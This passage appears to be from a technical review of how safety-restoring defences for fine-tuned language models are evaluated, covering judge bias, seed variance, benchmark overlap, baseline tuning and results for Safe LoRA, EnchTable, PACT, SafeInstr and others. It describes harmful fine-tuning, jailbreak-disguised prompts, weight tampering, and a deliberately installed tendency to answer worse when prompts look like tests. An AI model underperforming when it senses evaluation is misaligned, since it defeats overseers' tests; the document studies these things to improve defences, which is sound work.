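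In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo judged pairs of harmful responses that were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to answer. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the response with the apology almost every time. When the responses came from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order in which the judge saw the responses changed it by up to about 30.

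This bias matters for any method that works by adding refusals, because a repaired model that apologises and then complies could be rated safer for the apology. But the size of the bias may be different for Llama Guard 3, which was trained to classify safety and labels one response at a time. The experiments used general chat models that compared two responses at a time.

Specialised judges have their own weaknesses. Eiras et al. (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the responses could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 0.24. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, sometimes on purpose.

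The bleakest figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked Llama Guard 3 and three other safety judges against more than 6,000 human labels and concluded that on average they did little better than chance. The test was unusually hard because the responses came mostly from jailbreak attacks, and people labelled only those that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The human labellers found 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (about 22%) to be harmful. Accuracy on a sample of likely false alarms is weak evidence of accuracy on plain refusals, which make up most of the responses in an ordinary safety test.

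The paper's correction is still useful for comparing repairs. It multiplies the reported unsafe rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people agree are harmful. Suppose method A has a reported rate of 8% and method B 10%. If people confirm 90% of the flags for A but only half of those for B, the corrected rates are 7.2% and 5%, so B is safer. The correction requires human labels for a sample of flagged responses from each method, perhaps a hundred. It doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed.

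Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote of three judge models, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. The vote was more reliable than single judges, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected it.

### Variation between identical runs

Two runs of the same experiment can give different results even with the same judge and prompts. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the models on SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts.

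After four epochs on Dolly, the share of harmful requests that the Llama model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 prompts between models that differed only in their seed. This was the most extreme case in the paper, and the variation came from randomness in both training and the responses, which were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 (a higher temperature makes less likely tokens more common). The rates also varied when one model was asked the same questions five times, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning.

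The standard errors used so far don't include this variation. A range of nine points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly four. With that much variation, the unsafe rates of two repair methods run once each would need to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With five runs each, a difference of about five points would be enough. Rates near zero may vary less, so these thresholds are probably too strict for a model that refuses nearly everything.

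*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the same thing prompt by prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label flipped between runs was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. The models also complied least often at the highest temperature, but the paper warns that this may be because their responses were less coherent, which again would have little to do with safety.

Seemingly minor choices can even reverse a trend. Fraser and colleagues found that more epochs either increased harmful compliance or left it at its raised level, whereas in the later retest unsafe rates mostly came back down. The retest used different data, newer Qwen models and a learning rate ten times higher. Fraser and colleagues also call their two models instruction-tuned, but the paper links to the pre-trained versions, which would have had little safety training to lose.

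Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can together make a fair comparison of defences impossible. Fraser and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time and suggest that five runs of one model may be more useful than single runs of five. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead tested several models, and each entry in their main results comes from one checkpoint. The small differences on BoolQ could therefore easily change with another seed. The larger ones, such as Llama-8B's on GSM8K, deserve more confidence but would also benefit from repeat runs.

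### Limits of the retest

Some of the gains in accuracy may come from better formatting rather than more skill. Vishnubhotla and colleagues extracted answers with fixed text patterns, and acknowledge that differences in format could make a model look worse than it is. Before fine-tuning, Llama-1B scored 19% on ARC's multiple-choice questions and 42% on BoolQ's true-or-false ones, both worse than guessing. Qwen-8B scored 24% on Science10k but 86% on ARC. These models probably gave many answers that the patterns didn't match, and learned partly how to format answers during fine-tuning. Choosing settings by accuracy still makes sense, because a user may need the format too, but keeping a format is an easier test for Safe LoRA than keeping a skill.

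The team also didn't measure over-refusal, because it used XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and left out its 250 safe ones. With Safe LoRA, the most accurate Llama-8B maths model had a lower unsafe rate than the original model, but it may also refuse more harmless requests.

The retest covered only one repair, Safe LoRA, on models of up to 8 billion parameters from two families, all tuned with LoRA and tested in English. A change of language alone could alter the results. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* trained models on harmless data translated into nine languages and found that the effect on safety depended heavily on both the training language and the test language, with harmful compliance rising fourfold in some settings.

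## Gains that hold only on the benchmark

A repair can do well on a sound test and still fail elsewhere, because its gain may depend on something particular to that test. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 80% of 1,000 harmful prompts. A repair cuts the rate to 10% on the 700 prompts that resemble the data used to make the repair, but only to 60% on the other 300. The overall rate falls to 25%, which understates how often the model gives unsafe responses to prompts unlike that data.

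### How a test can flatter a repair

Several features of an experiment can produce such a gain. Training and test prompts may share a source and so cover the same topics in similar words. RESTA's safety vector, built from CatQA questions and then tested on CatQA, is the clearest case so far. If the judge was trained on the same data as the repair, both can miss a kind of harm absent from that data. Researchers may also choose a method's settings based on the test results, which fits the settings to those particular prompts. Finally, they may use only one style of prompt or one downstream task.

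The style of the prompts can change which model looks safer. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) tested models on plain harmful questions and on 5,000 questions disguised with jailbreaks. Qwen-72B gave safe responses to 94% of the plain questions and GPT-3.5 to 89%. On the disguised questions, the rates were 7% for Qwen-72B and 73% for GPT-3.5. The researchers had picked the disguised questions that drew the most unsafe responses across the models they tested. This selection lowers the scores, perhaps GPT-3.5's less than a typical open model's, but it probably doesn't explain the whole 66-point gap.

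The choice of test model can also change which defence looks better. On Llama-2-13B, Self-Reminder cut the success rate of the disguised questions from 34% to 13%, while having GPT paraphrase each request cut it to 21%. On Mistral-7B, Self-Reminder cut the rate only from 94% to 86%, while paraphrasing cut it to 25%.

### Tracing EnchTable's data

Wu and colleagues made EnchTable's safety vector with harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, then tested repaired models on SALAD-Bench, CatQA, DangerousQA and HarmfulQA. None of the four is a part of BeaverTails, but a benchmark with a different name can still contain the same questions. SALAD-Bench's base set comes from these sources:

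| Source | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to write harmful questions | 15,433 | 72% |
| HH-harmless | 4,184 | 20% |
| HH-red-team | 659 | 3% |
| AdvBench | 359 | 2% |
| Five other public sets | 683 | 3% |

BeaverTails isn't on the list of SALAD-Bench's sources, but both datasets include questions from HH-red-team, a collection of people's attempts to get harmful answers out of Anthropic's models. A few questions could appear in both, though most of SALAD-Bench was newly written. The AdvBench row matters for other papers because a method tested on both AdvBench and SALAD-Bench may be tested on some of the same questions twice.

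Li, Dong and colleagues filtered out harmless questions with a model trained on SafeRLHF, a dataset from much the same team as BeaverTails. The remaining questions therefore partly reflect that team's view of what is harmful.

The judge has a more direct link to BeaverTails. The original MD-Judge, introduced in the SALAD-Bench paper, was trained partly on BeaverTails' training set. Wu and colleagues used a later version, MD-Judge-v0.2, whose training data may differ. If that data still includes BeaverTails, EnchTable's safety training and the judge's training used the same kind of answers. A repaired model could then look safer than it is if its remaining harmful answers are unlike those in BeaverTails.

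This probably explains little of EnchTable's gain, because MD-Judge also works well on unfamiliar data. It labelled 83.7% of responses correctly on HarmBench and 79.3% on LifeTox, a dataset of life advice, while GPT-4 scored 84.5% and 77.4%. Its errors can shift an unsafe rate by several points, but they are unlikely to make a small improvement look like a drop as large as the coding model's.

EnchTable's settings are less closely tied to the test. Wu and colleagues tried different settings on the same safety and coding tests that they used for the main comparison, but their default β did not give the lowest unsafe rate. It also worked on models for maths and medicine and on two other architectures. This is only a partial check on the settings, because all the models were tested on the same harmful prompts.

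EnchTable's gain therefore holds across more than one task and architecture, and the results on ten jailbreaks make it unlikely that the gain depends on questions being asked plainly. Whether scores from another judge, with no connection to BeaverTails, would show a similar improvement remains untested.

### Tracing HyperSafe's data

HyperSafe's training data is much closer to its main test. Its harmful training prompts and 700 of its test prompts come from separate parts of BeaverTails, and Aliev and colleagues used Beaver-dam-7B, the judge trained on BeaverTails data, to label the responses. Keeping the two sets of prompts separate rules out simple memorisation, but not a classifier that has learned BeaverTails' 14 categories of harm and its typical wording.

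The near-zero harmful rates on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, which weren't used in training, show that the classifier recognises more than BeaverTails prompts. But all three test sets consist of plain requests, so they don't test whether it would recognise a disguised one.

Sharing a source with the judge matters less for HyperSafe than for most methods, because HyperSafe replaces the model's answer with a refusal, which any competent judge would label safe. The choice of judge has more effect on the harmful rate measured before the repair, and therefore on how large the improvement looks.

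The test on held-out datasets is good but easier than it sounds, because the 18 training datasets usually included some that were similar to the four held out. For example, one group of four included Alpaca, while six other general-instruction datasets stayed in the training data. When Aliev and colleagues removed those six, the harmful rate on BeaverTails rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. Removing any other category of dataset raised it to at most 0.15%.

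Part of that rise may come from less training data. The other categories contained only two or three datasets each, and Aliev and colleagues found that results worsened sharply once they removed more than four. Even 4.88% is far below the 21% average for the same models without a repair. But the test suggests that HyperSafe would be less reliable on a downstream task unlike any it has learned from.

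Aliev and colleagues also varied several of HyperSafe's settings on the first group of four datasets, so those weren't entirely held out. The method did about as well on the other eight datasets and on Qwen, so the choice of settings probably didn't produce the gain.

### Safe LoRA on three tasks and four models

Testing a method on only one task can miss a complete failure on another. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared Safe LoRA with their own method, PACT. PACT finds the 50 tokens, such as "cannot" and "but", whose probability safety training most increases when a model answers harmful prompts. It then penalises the model during fine-tuning if its probabilities for those tokens drift from the aligned model's.

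They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 examples from one task mixed with 500 harmful examples from AdvBench. The tasks were GSM8K (maths problems), SST-2 (sentiment classification) and AG News (sorting articles by topic). Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the unsafe rates on two sets of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, all in per cent. AsFT, another method that acts during fine-tuning, penalises weight changes that stray from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model.

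| Method | GSM8K | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 / 1.6 / 7.0 | 87.2 / 1.6 / 7.0 | 83.2 / 1.6 / 7.0 |
| No defence | 81.7 / 71.3 / 94.5 | 95.9 / 92.7 / 95.0 | 89.9 / 83.7 / 95.0 |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7 / 15.7 / 44.5 | 92.6 / 92.0 / 95.0 | 91.1 / 94.9 / 95.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 / 9.3 / 48.0 | 95.4 / 80.2 / 93.5 | 89.1 / 30.7 / 70.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 / 9.3 / 29.5 | 92.8 / 6.4 / 20.5 | 89.1 / 5.8 / 13.5 |

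On GSM8K, Safe LoRA removed about half of the unsafe responses on HarmBench and more than three-quarters on StrongREJECT. It removed almost none on SST-2 and AG News, and on AG News the rate of unsafe responses on StrongREJECT was 11 points higher than with no defence.

One possible reason is that Safe LoRA changed the GSM8K update a lot and the AG News update very little, since it lowered accuracy by eight points on GSM8K but not at all on AG News. This could happen if the same similarity threshold selected many layers on GSM8K and few on AG News. Counting the layers projected on each task would show whether it did, and a different threshold might make Safe LoRA work on AG News.

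The results also vary with the model. These are the StrongREJECT rates after fine-tuning on GSM8K with the same share of harmful data:

| Model | No defence | Safe LoRA | AsFT | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 15.7% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.5% | 67.4% | 88.5% | 12.1% |

AsFT beats Safe LoRA on Qwen but loses to it by 97 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Safe LoRA's near-perfect result there may again come from undoing the fine-tuning, since its accuracy of 72.9% was slightly below the original model's 73.4%.

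Wang, Shi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their only judge. In other tests, it often marked one-word answers as unsafe, and SST-2 and AG News both teach a model to give very short answers. However, a control run makes it less likely that the judge explains Safe LoRA's failure. After training on AG News without any harmful examples, the undefended model had unsafe rates of 1.3% on StrongREJECT and 8.0% on HarmBench, about the same as the original model.

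In the same control, fine-tuning on AG News without harmful examples did almost no damage, so it provides little evidence about whether the methods protect against harmless fine-tuning. With 5% harmful examples, the StrongREJECT rate was 73.2% without a defense and 71.6% with Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA therefore failed on AG News against harmful training data, but it might still repair the smaller losses that harmless data can cause.

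### A proposed standard of four checks

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, propose four checks that a defence should pass before anyone accepts its gain as general. They study a different problem from unsafe responses, which they call an installed gap. They fine-tune a model so that it answers multiple-choice questions worse when the prompt looks like a test than when it looks like ordinary use:

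gap = accuracy in ordinary use − accuracy under test

A defence is a change to the fine-tuning that makes this gap smaller. It passes if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The reduction is larger than chance would explain. The researchers ask 48 questions with 20 different prompt templates each, redraw the 48 questions at random 5,000 times, and recalculate the change in the gap each time. The whole 95% interval must show a reduction.
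2. The reduction also appears on 300 new questions from subjects that were not in the training data, and exceeds two standard errors there.
3. The change in the weights matches the claimed mechanism. A ratio compares how far the update moves along the direction that creates the gap with how far it moves along the direction that teaches the task. A ratio of 0.6 or more means that the defence shrank the whole update, and a lower one means that it targeted the gap.
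4. The defence also works on a second kind of gap, with a reduction of similar size. The second gap involves sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Grouping the answers by question in the first check makes a large difference to the width of the intervals. For one defence, the interval is 23 points wide, but treating every answer as independent would have narrowed it to 10.

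That defence, a modified training algorithm called AC-AdamW, came closest to passing. It cut the gap by 15.6 points on the original 48 questions but by only 5.2 on the 300 new ones, below the required 7.4. It also lowered accuracy in ordinary use from 52.9% to 41.0%. The gain seems to hold mainly on the original questions, but the interval for the 15.6-point reduction runs from 4.6 to 27.3, so the true reduction could be about 5 points on both sets.

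None of the 46 cells in the audit passed all four checks. A cell is usually one training recipe with one random seed, though a few are baselines or toy models. An earlier version on Konrad's website, *A Minimum Acceptance Standard for Safe Fine-Tuning Defense Evaluations*, covered 43 cells from nine families of defence, and none of those passed every check either.

The finding that none of the 46 cells passed is much weaker evidence about the defences than it seems. Only 14 cells had a result for the first check, and only Safe LoRA had results for all four. Since a missing result blocks a pass, the other 45 could not have passed however well the defences worked. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes the same effect in its own audit of safety benchmarks, where no result could earn the top grade because two of the six required checks didn't exist yet. Konrad and colleagues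 state that missing evidence is not failure, but a reader who sees only "none of 46" could easily miss this.

### Safe LoRA under the four checks

Konrad and colleagues ran Safe LoRA's published projection code on Gemma-2-2B and scored it as failing every check:

| Check | Safe LoRA's result | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than chance | Gap fell by 5.0 points, interval from a fall of 16.0 to a rise of 6.3 | Whole interval shows a fall |
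| New questions | Gap fell by 2.7 points | More than 4.1 points |
| Mechanism | Ratio of 0.891 | Below 0.6, if Safe LoRA claims to target the gap |
| Second task | Gap fell by 30.0 points | Within 6.5 points of the first task's 2.7 |

The first two failures are clear because neither test found a reliable reduction. Whether the third is a failure depends on how one reads Safe LoRA's claim. Hsu and colleagues never said it targets a gap of this kind, and Konrad and colleagues accept that it passes if it is classed as a method that shrinks updates. Safe LoRA's ratio matches that of ordinary training with no defence to three decimal places. This would happen if the method only shrank the update, or if it skipped the layer they examined.

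The fourth failure is odd because Safe LoRA did far better on the second task than on the first. It failed because the rule requires similar reductions on both tasks. It would have passed a rule that required only a reliable reduction on the second. Konrad and colleagues also treat sycophancy as unusable for AC-AdamW, because the undefended model got every test-framed question wrong, yet they score Safe LoRA on it. If they had excluded sycophancy for both, no cell would have had four results.

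This audit provides little evidence about whether Safe LoRA restores refusals, because the method's projection comes from the difference between a chat model and its base model, which has no obvious connection to a deliberately installed tendency to fail tests. Konrad and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of gap in one model family, and they checked other families only briefly.

Three of the four checks carry over to unsafe rates. An evaluator can measure the change in the unsafe rate instead of the change in the gap, group the harmful prompts by topic, and then test on new topics and a new task. The mechanism check is less useful here because someone choosing a repair for a medical model needs to know whether it works, even if it works by shrinking the update rather than by isolating safety.

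### A held-out test

A held-out test of EnchTable could change the prompts, the judge, the task and the model family one at a time, and then all together. Before starting, the testers would fix every setting, including β and the layers to edit, and write down which results would count against the method.

- Prompts: people who haven't worked on EnchTable write 500 harmful prompts, covering 100 topics in five styles each. The styles could be a direct question, an instruction, a role play, a request inside a long document and a message late in a conversation. They also write 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.
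- Judge: a second judge, trained on neither BeaverTails nor SALAD-Bench, labels the same responses as MD-Judge. People label a random sample of 200, plus some on which the two judges disagree.
- Task: the testers fine-tune an aligned model on harmless questions about contracts, a field that EnchTable's authors haven't tried.
- Model family: they repeat the coding test on a Gemma model, since EnchTable's main tests cover Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

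The testers need to check the new prompts for overlap with BeaverTails, the old test sets and both judges' training data. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for web agents, checks for exact copies and for prompts with the same meaning. It still found that simple programs could exploit regularities in how its examples were written. The testers could therefore also train a word-counting classifier on the old prompts and see whether it separates the new harmful prompts from the harmless ones. If it does, the new prompts are probably too similar in wording to the old.

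Evaluators should also read some prompts exactly as the model receives them. In Li, Fan and Zhuang's audit, one edit to the answer labels never reached the scoring program on two benchmarks, so the model saw the original prompts. The same mistake here would make a repair look perfectly stable across styles.

Each run measures the unsafe rate before and after the repair and calculates

share removed = (rate before − rate after) ÷ rate before

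On its original coding test, EnchTable's attention variant removed 96% of unsafe responses. A new run can reasonably be treated as evidence against a general gain if the share removed is less than half the original share (48% here), or if the 95% interval for the reduction includes zero. The choice of half is a judgement, and a hospital might want a stricter threshold. If the rate of unsafe responses before the repair is below about 10%, the run isn't evidence either way, because there is too little to remove.

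A run should also fail if refusals of the harmless prompts rise by more than, say, five percentage points or task accuracy falls by more than three.

Five hundred prompts are enough for a rule like this. Suppose the unsafe rate falls from 30% to 15%. In the worst case, the model responds alike to all five prompts on a topic, which leaves 100 independent observations. The confidence interval for the reduction would still run from about 4 to 26 percentage points, even without pairing the results. Repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds would show how much of any difference comes from random variation in training.

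Changing one thing at a time helps to locate a failure. If the gain disappears only under the second judge, the labels are probably the problem, and the human sample can show which judge is right. If the repair fails only on the contract model, it may need different settings for each task. The final run combines the changes because a method could pass each test separately and still fail when everything changes at once, as it would for someone repairing an unfamiliar model.

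The StrongREJECT results from Wang, Shi and colleagues show how the rule works for a change of task or model. With Qwen on GSM8K as the original test, Safe LoRA removed 78% of unsafe responses, so it must remove at least 39% elsewhere to meet the rule. It removed only 1% on SST-2 and 25% on Gemma, and it increased unsafe responses on AG News, so its original gain is not general. PACT removed 87% on the original test and at least 86% on every other task and model. It meets the rule for both kinds of change, but Llama Guard 3 judged every response, so the result still needs to be checked with a second judge.

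## Giving every method the same tuning effort

A new method can also look good because the baselines ran at poor settings. Each method has settings to choose, such as a learning rate, a threshold or a strength, and researchers usually know best which values suit their own method. Fraser and colleagues note that most experiments run just once at one fixed setting, because computing is expensive. Of the baselines, ordinary fine-tuning with no defence tends to be tuned least carefully.

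### Ordinary fine-tuning with better settings

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the safety lost in fine-tuning on harmless data is due to poor training settings. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, 15.96% of its responses to harmful prompts contained no refusal phrase. Better settings cut that to 4.62%, with similar scores on MT-Bench.

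The changes that helped all make training steadier. One is a lower learning rate, with more passes over the data to compensate. Another is a larger batch, so that each update averages over more examples. Gradient accumulation has much the same effect as a larger batch, because it combines several batches before each update. Kim and colleagues think that small batches and high learning rates move a model's weights out of a region where its refusals still work.

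They then kept a running average of the weights during training and used the average as the final model:

θ_average ← η × θ_average + (1 − η) × θ

The average starts at the original weights, which still make up a share of η^T after T updates. With η = 0.999 and 1,000 updates, that share is 37%. Averaging keeps the model closer to the original weights, much as a parameter edit does when it shrinks the fine-tuning update. It brought the unsafe rate down to about 2.7% without any safety data.

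The choice of data also mattered. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, gave an unsafe rate of 0.0% with no defence. By contrast, *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) selected the harmless Dolly examples that most damage safety. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the paper suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution.

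Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, they derive theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep as it gains a skill. Both papers could be right, since a limit may exist while most published training runs fall well short of it.

Better fine-tuning settings can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model, but they change how to interpret a repair's results. If a repair takes a carelessly fine-tuned model from 16% unsafe to 5%, it has done about as well as more careful fine-tuning would have. Kim and colleagues also judged settings by both safety and usefulness. Someone who picks the most accurate checkpoint, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend, may not get the safer settings.

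### Mixing in safety examples

The next simplest method is to mix refusals into the training data, as SafeInstr does. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared it with methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Three of these did well enough on harmless data to go on to a harder test:

- DER (Dark Experience Replay) stores some safety prompts with the scores the aligned model gave each possible token. During fine-tuning, it penalises the squared difference between the new scores and the stored ones.
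- A-GEM (Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory) checks each update against stored safety examples and removes the part that would make the model worse on them.
- LwF (Learning without Forgetting) uses no safety data. It keeps the model's internal activations on the new task close to those of the aligned model.

Alssum and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K's maths problems. Each cell below gives the unsafe rate and then maths accuracy, in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the share of harmless but alarming prompts that the model refused after training on the data with 10% harmful examples. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and on the user's data, and penalises drift in the weights.

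| Method | Harmless data | 10% harmful data | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 76.7 / 22.4 | 1.3 |
| SafeInstr | – | 5.8 / 21.4 | – |
| Lisa | 0 / 19.6 | 1.8 / 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Safe LoRA | – | 24.4 / 23.0 | – |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 2.3 / 20.8 | 14.4 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 16.6 / 20.6 | – |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.7 / 20.4 | 3.0 |

SafeInstr removed more than 90% of the unsafe responses and lowered accuracy by one point. DER and Lisa removed a few more, but they also refused many harmless prompts. We have no over-refusal figure for SafeInstr, so we can't tell which of the three is best. The accuracy figures come from 500 problems, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

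LwF seems to offer the best balance, but someone may have copied the wrong numbers into its results. Its unsafe rates with 10% harmful data match its rates on harmless data to the decimal on all three tasks in the paper. With 20% harmful data, its unsafe rate on GSM8K jumped to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

The plain fine-tuning baseline may also be weaker than it needed to be. Alssum and colleagues used one learning rate and a batch size of 5 for every task and model, although four of them had co-written Kim and colleagues' paper on how much those settings matter. That paper's advice may not carry over exactly, because Alssum and colleagues used LoRA, which often needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The aligned model had also learned to refuse from a fairly small dataset, and DER replays part of that dataset.

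SafeInstr also does well on a model with much more safety training. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 100 safety examples to 1,000 maths problems and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. The unsafe rate was 7.9%, compared with 33.0% for plain fine-tuning. None of the other eight defences in the paper did better, including the researchers' own method, which had an unsafe rate of 8.7% but higher maths accuracy (76.0% against 70.4%). But with 30% harmful data, SafeInstr's unsafe rate was 50.5%, while their method's stayed at 8.7%.

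When the fine-tuning data is harmless, as it ordinarily is, a new method should have to beat safety-data mixing. The mixing may need tuning too, because *AsFT* (2025) found that SafeInstr, which mixes in safety data, works well only within a narrow range of learning rates.

### Defences that hold until the model learns

An early paper on this problem, *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), tested four defences, including Lisa, and found that all of them failed at high learning rates or after many epochs. After fine-tuning, the paper's own method, also called Antidote, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input on harmful examples, then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero.

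These are their results for Llama 2 7B on GSM8K with 20% harmful data, again as unsafe rate and then accuracy:

| Learning rate | Plain fine-tuning | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 / 4.3 | 52.3 / 4.0 | 53.5 / 4.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3 / 14.0 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 61.8 / 11.2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 / 23.1 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 65.6 / 17.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8 / 21.9 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 65.3 / 16.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 79.8 / 23.3 | 77.3 / 24.7 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

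At the lowest learning rate, all three models are about equally safe because none of them has learned the task. Kim and colleagues' advice is limited for the same reason, since a low enough rate protects refusals by preventing the model from learning. With Lisa, the model also became less safe as it learned to do maths. Between epochs 5 and 10, its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 21.7% and its unsafe rate rose from 54.8% to 71.5%.

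Comparing the methods at the same learning rate can mislead, because they learn at different speeds. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, Antidote's unsafe rate is 8.5 points lower than Lisa's, but its accuracy is also 4.3 points lower. It is fairer to compare models with similar accuracy. At about 14% accuracy, Lisa's unsafe rate is 64.4%, and Antidote's would be about 63.5%, by linear interpolation between its two nearest results. At 20% to 22% accuracy, Lisa's unsafe rate is 73.2% and Antidote's is 68.8%. Antidote is still safer once the model has learned the task, but by roughly half the 8.5-point gap seen at 10⁻³.

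### One setting for each rival, or a search

Baseline tuning differed greatly between two 2026 papers. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) propose a fine-tuning method that limits the number of safety examples that may get much worse, rather than the average loss. They ran each baseline at a single setting, taken from its original paper where possible. Ham and colleagues searched over settings for six of their eight baselines.

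That search happened to include the three settings that Entesari and Fazlyab used for Lisa, AsFT and Safe LoRA. The table shows how those settings performed in Ham and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, with maths problems and 10% harmful data.

| Method | Entesari and Fazlyab's setting | Unsafe / accuracy | Ham and colleagues' choice | Unsafe / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa (penalty for drift) | 0.01 | 73.6 / 66.9 | 10 | 26.8 / 69.1 |
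| AsFT (penalty) | 1 | 38.0 / 63.5 | 10 | 26.0 / 68.3 |
| Safe LoRA (threshold) | 0.5 | 29.9 / 73.0 | 0.6 | 26.0 / 72.8 |

At the fixed settings, Lisa appears to barely improve on plain fine-tuning, which had an unsafe rate of 75.2%. After the search, the three methods are within a point of each other on safety. The choice between a penalty of 1 and 10 changed AsFT's safety by 12 points and its accuracy by 5, although the AsFT paper describes any penalty between 0.1 and 10 as generally sufficient.

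This doesn't prove that the methods Entesari and Fazlyab compared with theirs would have matched it given the same tuning. Their study used other models, and half the training data in its main tests was harmful. Their own method also gained little from tuning. Across the nine settings they tried, its unsafe rate ranged from 30.0% to 35.0%, and the setting they chose had a rate of 32.0%.

The missing searches matter most on GSM8K, where every method trades safety for skill. With Qwen-3.5-4B, Entesari and Fazlyab's method had an unsafe rate of 36.0% and an accuracy of 26.7%. Safe LoRA was equally safe but solved only 13.5% of the problems, fewer than the model solved before fine-tuning. SafeGrad, which adjusts updates that conflict with safety, had an unsafe rate of 49.5% and an accuracy of 54.2%. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that their method gets the most skill out of a model while keeping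 it as safe as the aligned one. But a lower threshold might have preserved more of Safe LoRA's accuracy, and a stronger setting might have made SafeGrad safer.

The best results in Ham and colleagues' search are identical to those in their main comparison, so they seem to have chosen settings using the test results, which would make the baselines look slightly better than they are. They also tuned on maths and reused the settings for other tasks, so we can't tell whether tuning on sentiment classification would have lowered AsFT's 56.4% unsafe rate there.

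Their own method stays safer than the baselines only if it has enough training data. It relies on two adapters prepared in advance, and their experiments varied the number of examples and epochs used to train these adapters. With at least 500 examples for each adapter, the unsafe rate was at most 11.7%, compared with 17.2% for the best baseline setting in their search. With only 100 examples, it was 20.8%. The setting that gave 11.7% also had lower accuracy than the baseline, at 69.2% compared with 73.8%.

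Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tuned some methods more than others in *SafeCOMM*, a study of telecom models. They fine-tuned three models on questions about mobile networks and searched Safe LoRA's threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. About 0.6 worked best, the same value that Ham and colleagues chose. For SafeMERGE, they searched both the threshold and how strongly to blend in the safety adapter. For SafeInstr, they used a fixed amount of safety data.

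| Llama 2 on the largest telecom dataset | Task accuracy | Unsafe, DirectHarm | Unsafe, telecom prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 38.7% | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| SafeInstr | 38.7% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 37.3% | 10.2% | 6.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 38.5% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

SafeMERGE, which several of the same researchers had developed, was the safest method in every comparison of this kind and the only one with two tuned settings. Its lead over SafeInstr on the 125 telecom prompts was two or three responses. For telecom, SafeInstr had 2,500 safety examples, about 0.5% of the training data, compared with about 16% on the two smaller datasets. More safety examples might have made it as safe as SafeMERGE. Tuning can't fully explain the results, though, because the untuned SafeInstr still beat the tuned Safe LoRA.

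### What counts as equal effort

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) has a more systematic design. The benchmark grew out of SafeTuneBed and tests defences that developers build into a model before releasing it. The threat is harsher than ordinary fine-tuning because it includes people with full access to the weights who are trying to undo the safety training.

For each combination of model and type of tampering, the benchmark runs a search of 40 trials and keeps the most harmful result. A trial counts only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% of its starting value. Without this cap, the search could pick a broken model that complies with every request but can't give useful answers. The software can also search a defence's own settings, so researchers can compare its default version with a tuned one.

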